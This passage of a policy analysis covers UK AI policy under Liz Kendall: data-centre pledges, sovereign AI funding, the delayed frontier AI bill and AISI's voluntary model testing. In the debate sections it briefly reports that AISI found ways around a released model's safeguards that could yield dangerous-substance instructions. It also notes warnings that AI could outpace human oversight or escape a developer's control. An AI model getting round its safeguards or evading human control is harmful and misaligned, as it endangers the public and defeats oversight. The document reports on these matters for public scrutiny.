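The larger loss was in Loughton, Essex, where Nscale had pledged £2 billion for a data centre and Microsoft had planned to fund what would be Britain's largest supercomputer. In March 2026 Nscale still expected the site to open that year. But the Guardian found a scaffolding yard there and no evidence of construction, according to Stan. In October, according to Ingham, the BBC reported that Microsoft had ended its involvement. The electricity supply due by the end of 2026 will not arrive until the next decade.

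Nscale says it is still committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power. It can hardly afford a long delay, because it lost $1 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenues of $140.6 million. Its other business with Microsoft continues outside Britain, in Norway, Portugal and the United States. Microsoft declined to comment on Loughton and has not said whether it will spend the money elsewhere in Britain. Its £22 billion investment runs to 2028, so it still has time to do so.

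Loughton has the problem that Kendall's November package was supposed to solve, though it is not in an AI Growth Zone. Between November 2024 and June 2025, requests to connect to the grid rose from 41 gigawatts to 125 gigawatts, more than twice Britain's peak demand. Data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts of that. Many of these projects are speculative and hold places in the queue that others need. The energy regulator, Ofgem, has proposed a deposit that developers would lose if they dropped out. The deposit for a 500-megawatt site would be between £119 million and £356 million. Ofgem opened its consultation on 29 July 2026, nine days after Kendall left office.

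Other pledges have gone better. Google announced the opening of its data centre at Waltham Cross, in Hertfordshire, alongside its £5 billion investment. That spending runs until 2027 and Salesforce's until 2030, so it is too soon to say whether the companies will spend the total they pledged.

### The turn to British AI

A week after OpenAI's pause, Kendall launched the Sovereign AI fund, which will invest £500 million in British AI companies. She had described the plan in January, so the pause did not prompt it. The venture capitalist James Wise chairs the fund, and its investment committee chooses companies without ministers' involvement. Kendall said in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026) that the companies can also use the largest public supercomputers for free and get visa decisions for recruits within one working day. The fund will pay the legal costs of a start-up that wants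 to become a British company. Its first investment was in Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure, and its second was in Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind scientist David Silver.

Kendall set out the reasoning at the Royal United Services Institute on 28 April, in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026). She said five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI compute, up from about 60% a year earlier. She thought a country in Britain's position could not make everything itself, but could become "an indispensable partner" by being very good at some things that others need, which would give it leverage over the companies and governments it relies on.

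She proposed that the government back more British companies in areas where the country is strong and work more closely with other "middle powers", such as Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea. These countries could invest together in parts of the AI industry and share research on testing models. As chair of the international network of AI security institutes, Britain would publish advice on testing methods that July. The existing partnerships she listed were modest. The one with Germany, for example, included a £6 million joint quantum project.

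The AI Hardware Plan followed in June and is worth £1.1 billion, according to *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*. It includes £120 million to help companies turn chip designs into working prototypes, £80 million for training, and £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank for a new fund run by Playground Global, an American investment firm. The remaining £750 million, about two thirds of the plan, is for a supercomputer with a mixture of chips. The government had committed up to £750 million to a supercomputer in Edinburgh by January, and Kendall did not make clear in her speech whether the plan's supercomputer was a second one.

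The most original part of the plan is how the government will buy the chips. It will spend £400 million of the supercomputer budget on new designs for inference, the work of running a trained model. It promises to spend £150 million of this on chips that start-ups have not yet brought to market, which should help those companies raise private investment. The other £250 million is for the most successful designs once they are on sale.

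All this extended the growth agenda more than it changed it. Clifford had recommended the Sovereign AI Unit. The November paper on growth zones had already called the government's approach "pragmatic not isolationist", and Kendall said at the Royal United Services Institute that Britain would still welcome foreign investment and remained committed to the American deal. Her argument for the agenda did change. In September 2025 she had presented American investment as a vote of confidence in Britain, but by April she was describing the concentration of computing power in a few companies as a danger, and public money for British firms as a way to reduce it. She did not mention Stargate UK in the speech, though it would have been a good example of how little control Britain has over such projects.

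The sums are tiny beside American investment. Microsoft alone has pledged Britain 44 times the size of the Sovereign AI fund, and OpenAI has promised $500 billion for Stargate in the United States. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, more than the entire fund. Kendall's answer was that Britain should specialise, which is plausible for chips. The British start-ups Fractile and Olix had each just raised $220 million, and the £400 million set aside for new chips is more than both rounds combined. She hoped Britain could win 5% of a world market worth $1 trillion by the early 2030s, but that was an illustration rather than a forecast.

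It is less clear how the money would give Britain lasting control. By June the fund had also invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Kendall did not explain in these speeches how the government would keep a successful company in British hands. She had cited DeepMind and Arm as successes when the American deal was announced, but Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and Japan's SoftBank had bought Arm in 2016.

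## The missing AI bill and the charge that safety was muted

Public funding for British AI grew, but the government did not introduce the law on frontier AI that Labour had promised. Critics see this as the clearest sign that the government put growth and good relations with Washington before safety. The delays began before Kendall took office, but she was technology secretary when the government left the bill out of its programme for 2026.

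### The promise and the delays

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government then planned a short bill that would require those companies to submit their models to AISI for testing, which they were already doing voluntarily.

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas but had put it off until at least the summer. Labour sources told the newspaper that the government wanted to align itself with Trump's new administration and was worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June Kyle decided to wait for a wider bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session of parliament.

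That session opened with the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws but included no AI bill. The speech did promise a law for sandboxes, in which regulators temporarily relax rules so that companies can test products. DSIT had already consulted on an "AI Growth Lab" of this kind. Its top official, Emran Mian, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the department had asked AI companies where regulation might be hindering their growth (*Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026)).

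Kyle had also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's remit, but it kept the testing of dangerous capabilities, which the planned bill would have made compulsory.

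### The critics' case

The charge rests largely on the order of events. Labour promised binding rules, Trump won the American election, and Labour sources then gave alignment with him as a reason for delay. The government dropped "safety" from AISI's name in the same month. In September Britain signed a memorandum that favoured "pro-innovation" AI policy, and its new technology secretary put growth first. In the next King's Speech, the government promised a law to relax rules for companies testing new products, but no law to bind frontier developers.

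Parliamentarians and campaigners had been pressing for legislation throughout. In March 2025 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his own bill to create an AI authority, arguing that well-designed rules help innovation. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the campaign group ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The group also called on Starmer to show independence from the White House.

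Critics gained a concrete example in June 2026, after Anthropic, a leading American developer, had released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. AISI had tested both models before release. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a peer said that AISI had found ways around Fable's safeguards, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted a law that would let AISI delay or prevent such launches in the UK.

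The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models and did not dispute the rest. She said sector regulators were best placed to deal with the risks. This was a weak answer, because a hospital or bank regulator can control how those institutions use a model but not whether a developer releases it. The American government had meanwhile forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, giving it less than 90 minutes, according to another peer. Britain had no comparable power over the models, although it had tested them before release.

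The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which now scrutinises AI policy, made a similar case in November. It has a Labour majority and a Labour chair, Liam Byrne. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's approach. For example, the government has no statutory right of access to models, and developers do not have to report serious incidents. The committee also listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims, of controls on how companies use models internally, and of a power to stop dangerous systems. It argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, so safety rules would help growth.

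### Other explanations for the delay

The first delays happened under Kyle and before the Technology Prosperity Deal existed, so neither Kendall nor the deal can explain them. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported that Labour already faced "mounting criticism" for failing to deliver the promised rules when Kendall was about to take over. A wider wish to stay close to Washington is a more plausible cause, since it predated the deal and people inside the party anonymously gave it as a reason at the time.

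Copyright accounts for some of the later delay. Once Kyle decided to cover copyright and safety in the same bill, it had to wait for AI companies and the creative industries to agree. Kendall set up four technical working groups on copyright and promised a full response by 18 March 2026, but that month she paused the reforms instead. The duty to submit models for testing had nothing to do with copyright, however, and ministers could have returned to the short bill they had first planned.

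Ministers had also long preferred to regulate AI where people use it, through existing regulators. The previous Conservative government shared this preference, so it was not a concession to Trump. It explains why Britain has no general AI law, but not why Labour dropped the exception it had promised for frontier developers, whose models can be used in every sector.

American pressure and the fear of putting off investors are therefore the best-documented reasons for the February 2025 delay. There is no comparable testimony about the May 2026 decision. By then the United States had suspended the deal, and OpenAI had cited regulation when it paused Stargate UK. This gave ministers reasons to avoid another dispute, but the evidence is only circumstantial.

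### What Kendall told parliament

On 3 December 2025 Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Kendall for a yes or no on whether there would be an AI bill before Britain had a working system for independent checks on AI products. Kendall said she was thinking about specific areas where the government might need to act "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill". "That sounds like a no," Onwurah replied. Kendall had given a reason to reject the wide bill that Kyle had proposed, but the manifesto had promised a narrow one.

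Kendall was clearer before the Lords committee on 3 March 2026. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a DSIT minister when the government was planning the bill, asked whether it still intended to give AISI a basis in law and how AISI could intervene if it found something really dangerous. Mian said that voluntary cooperation had been "very successful so far" and that companies had strengthened their safeguards after hearing from AISI's experts. He said much of this had to happen in private because it involved classified or commercially sensitive information. He did not describe any way to stop a release. When Jones asked whether the plan was to act case by case instead of creating an overall statutory responsibility, Kendall said yes.

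Kendall praised AISI and credited Sunak with creating it. She also told the peers that the people most ambitious for the technology "are often the most responsible", because they know it will succeed only if the public believes there are guardrails. This may be true of many developers, but it offers no protection against one that ignores AISI's findings. The public also cannot see how often developers reject AISI's advice, so the voluntary system is hard to judge from outside.

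MPs put 105 questions to Kendall and Mian on 8 July 2026, but a frontier AI law never came up (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). None of the three achievements Kendall said she was proudest of concerned the safety of frontier models. She complained that parliament was far too slow to regulate technology. The Online Safety Act had taken eight years from the first idea and was still not fully in force. A frontier AI law could easily take years too, which is an argument for starting early.

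### Grok, the under-16 ban and the testing of Mythos

Kendall's record on online harms is the main evidence against the charge. She said the sexualised deepfakes people were making with X's chatbot, Grok, in January 2026 broke British law, and she fully backed the regulator, Ofcom, to use its powers. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its relevant worldwide revenue or have its service blocked in Britain. Ofcom opened an investigation, X's owner, Elon Musk, accused the government of censorship, and X changed how Grok worked. Lord Drayson, a Labour peer, later praised Kendall as one of the few politicians to have taken on Musk and won.

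She was also willing to legislate. When officials told her that the Online Safety Act did not cover all AI chatbots, she announced that the government would close the gap on illegal content through the Crime and Policing Bill. She took a harder line on social media, telling MPs in July that the platforms "had their chance to make it safe and they failed", so the government would ban them from offering their services to under-16s. She said companies would still have to meet their other safety duties, because some children would get around the ban.

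Kendall did all this while the American deal was on hold and Washington was objecting to the Online Safety Act. Her actions are hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain would do nothing to upset the Trump administration or US technology companies.

The Grok case is less informative about frontier AI. The harm had already happened, the victims were identifiable and Ofcom had legal powers ready to use. With frontier models, the worst harms have not happened yet and the government would need a new law. Ministers also wanted more from the frontier developers than from X. They needed early access to models for AISI, and OpenAI and Google had announced large investments in Britain. A government that is firm with social media companies can still be reluctant to risk these relationships.

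Kendall generally gave companies a chance to act voluntarily and turned to the law when they didn't. This worked against Grok, but only after people had been hurt. Critics want legal powers over frontier AI in advance because a single failure could do far more damage.

AISI's testing is better evidence that frontier safety work continued. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find previously unknown weaknesses in software, and Kendall said at the Royal United Services Institute that AISI had tested and verified the claim. In June the minister in the Lords said that very few organisations besides AISI had been able to examine Mythos and Fable before their release. The government also used the results. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published joint guidance on defending against such models, and ministers sent advice to companies and regulators.

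None of this suggests that ministers had silenced AISI or lost interest in dangerous capabilities. But most critics object to developers deciding whether AISI can test their models and whether to act on the results, not to the quality of its tests. Developers still made both decisions under Kendall.

### The "double betrayal" and the limits of national law

In the same April speech, Kendall said that heeding calls, some of them in parliament, to "Pause AI" would be "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests, because other nations would exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage. At London Tech Week in June, she added that retreating from progress "wouldn't work even if we tried".

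The campaign group PauseAI replied that Kendall had misdescribed its position. In *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, it says it does not want Britain to stop alone while others race ahead, but wants an international agreement to pause only the most powerful systems until there is clear consensus that developers can build them safely. Kendall's argument applies to a pause by Britain alone but not to an international one, which would also bind Britain's competitors. It also has little bearing on the AI bill, since a duty to submit models for testing would not stop anyone from developing them.

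After leaving office, Kendall (2026) argued in *Prepare or decline*, an essay published on 30 November, that British law alone cannot deal with the most serious risks because the most powerful models are in the United States and China. If AI is going to kill people in Britain, she wrote, "it can just as easily do it from abroad".

Supporters of a law reply that it could set conditions for access to the British market. The peer who spoke in June wanted AISI to be able to block launches "in the UK", wherever the developer was based. The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on foreign companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Kendall had relied on British law to change the behaviour of an American company's chatbot.

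Each side is right about different risks. A market-access law could make developers hand over models, report incidents and fix weak safeguards before selling to British customers. It could not stop criminals abroad from using a model to attack British computers, or a developer from losing control of a system it had never released. A developer might also withhold its models. In March Lord Duncan of Springbank asked Kendall what she would do if American companies refused British conditions and left, since Britain had no equivalent to switch to. She replied only that companies had to follow the law.

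The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, used the same risk to argue against legislating. He told the BBC in December that a UK law could cut Britain off from the newest models, Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. The risk is real, but its size depends on what the law requires. Developers already give AISI early access voluntarily, so requiring it by law would be much less likely to drive them away than creating a power to veto releases.

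### Kendall and Burnham on human control

Most of Kendall's essay is about jobs, investment and British AI companies, but it goes further on safety than her main speeches as technology secretary. In April she had called for "greater control", meaning British influence over the technology. In November she wanted the government to commit to the principle that humans will ultimately control AI. She mentioned experts who expect AI systems to start improving themselves within a few years, if not sooner, and said time to prepare was running out.

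She called for greater transparency about the most powerful models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, action where safety is compromised and openness about serious incidents. In office she had supported AISI's voluntary testing, which covers part of this, but had not proposed requiring developers to do any of it. She also did not say in her discussion of safety that these measures should become legal duties. In April she had wanted to work with allies on standards and testing, and in November she still preferred international agreement to national law. She complained that AI had not been a top priority for the government "so far", a period that includes her ten months in charge of AI policy.

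Burnham made a very similar statement to MPs on the same day. He said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and proposed four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public good. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

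He was responding partly to a letter he had asked AISI to publish. AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be good enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The letter from AISI, which had supposedly been muted, was a much stronger public warning than any minister had given during Kendall's tenure.

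Legislation has not followed. Burnham's government seemed open to it in September, when a spokesperson said ministers should not assume existing rules would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

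Later that month, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give ministers broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If it became law, it could do much of what the missing AI bill was meant to do. But parliament had not passed the cyber security bill by 30 November. When the Prime Minister's Office summarised the bill that day, it described tougher cyber security rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, but did not mention such powers.

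Burnham announced no AI bill and asked companies to cooperate with AISI, much as Kendall had. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation. The G20 leaders do not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, more than three years after Labour won power promising binding rules. Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait until then to act.
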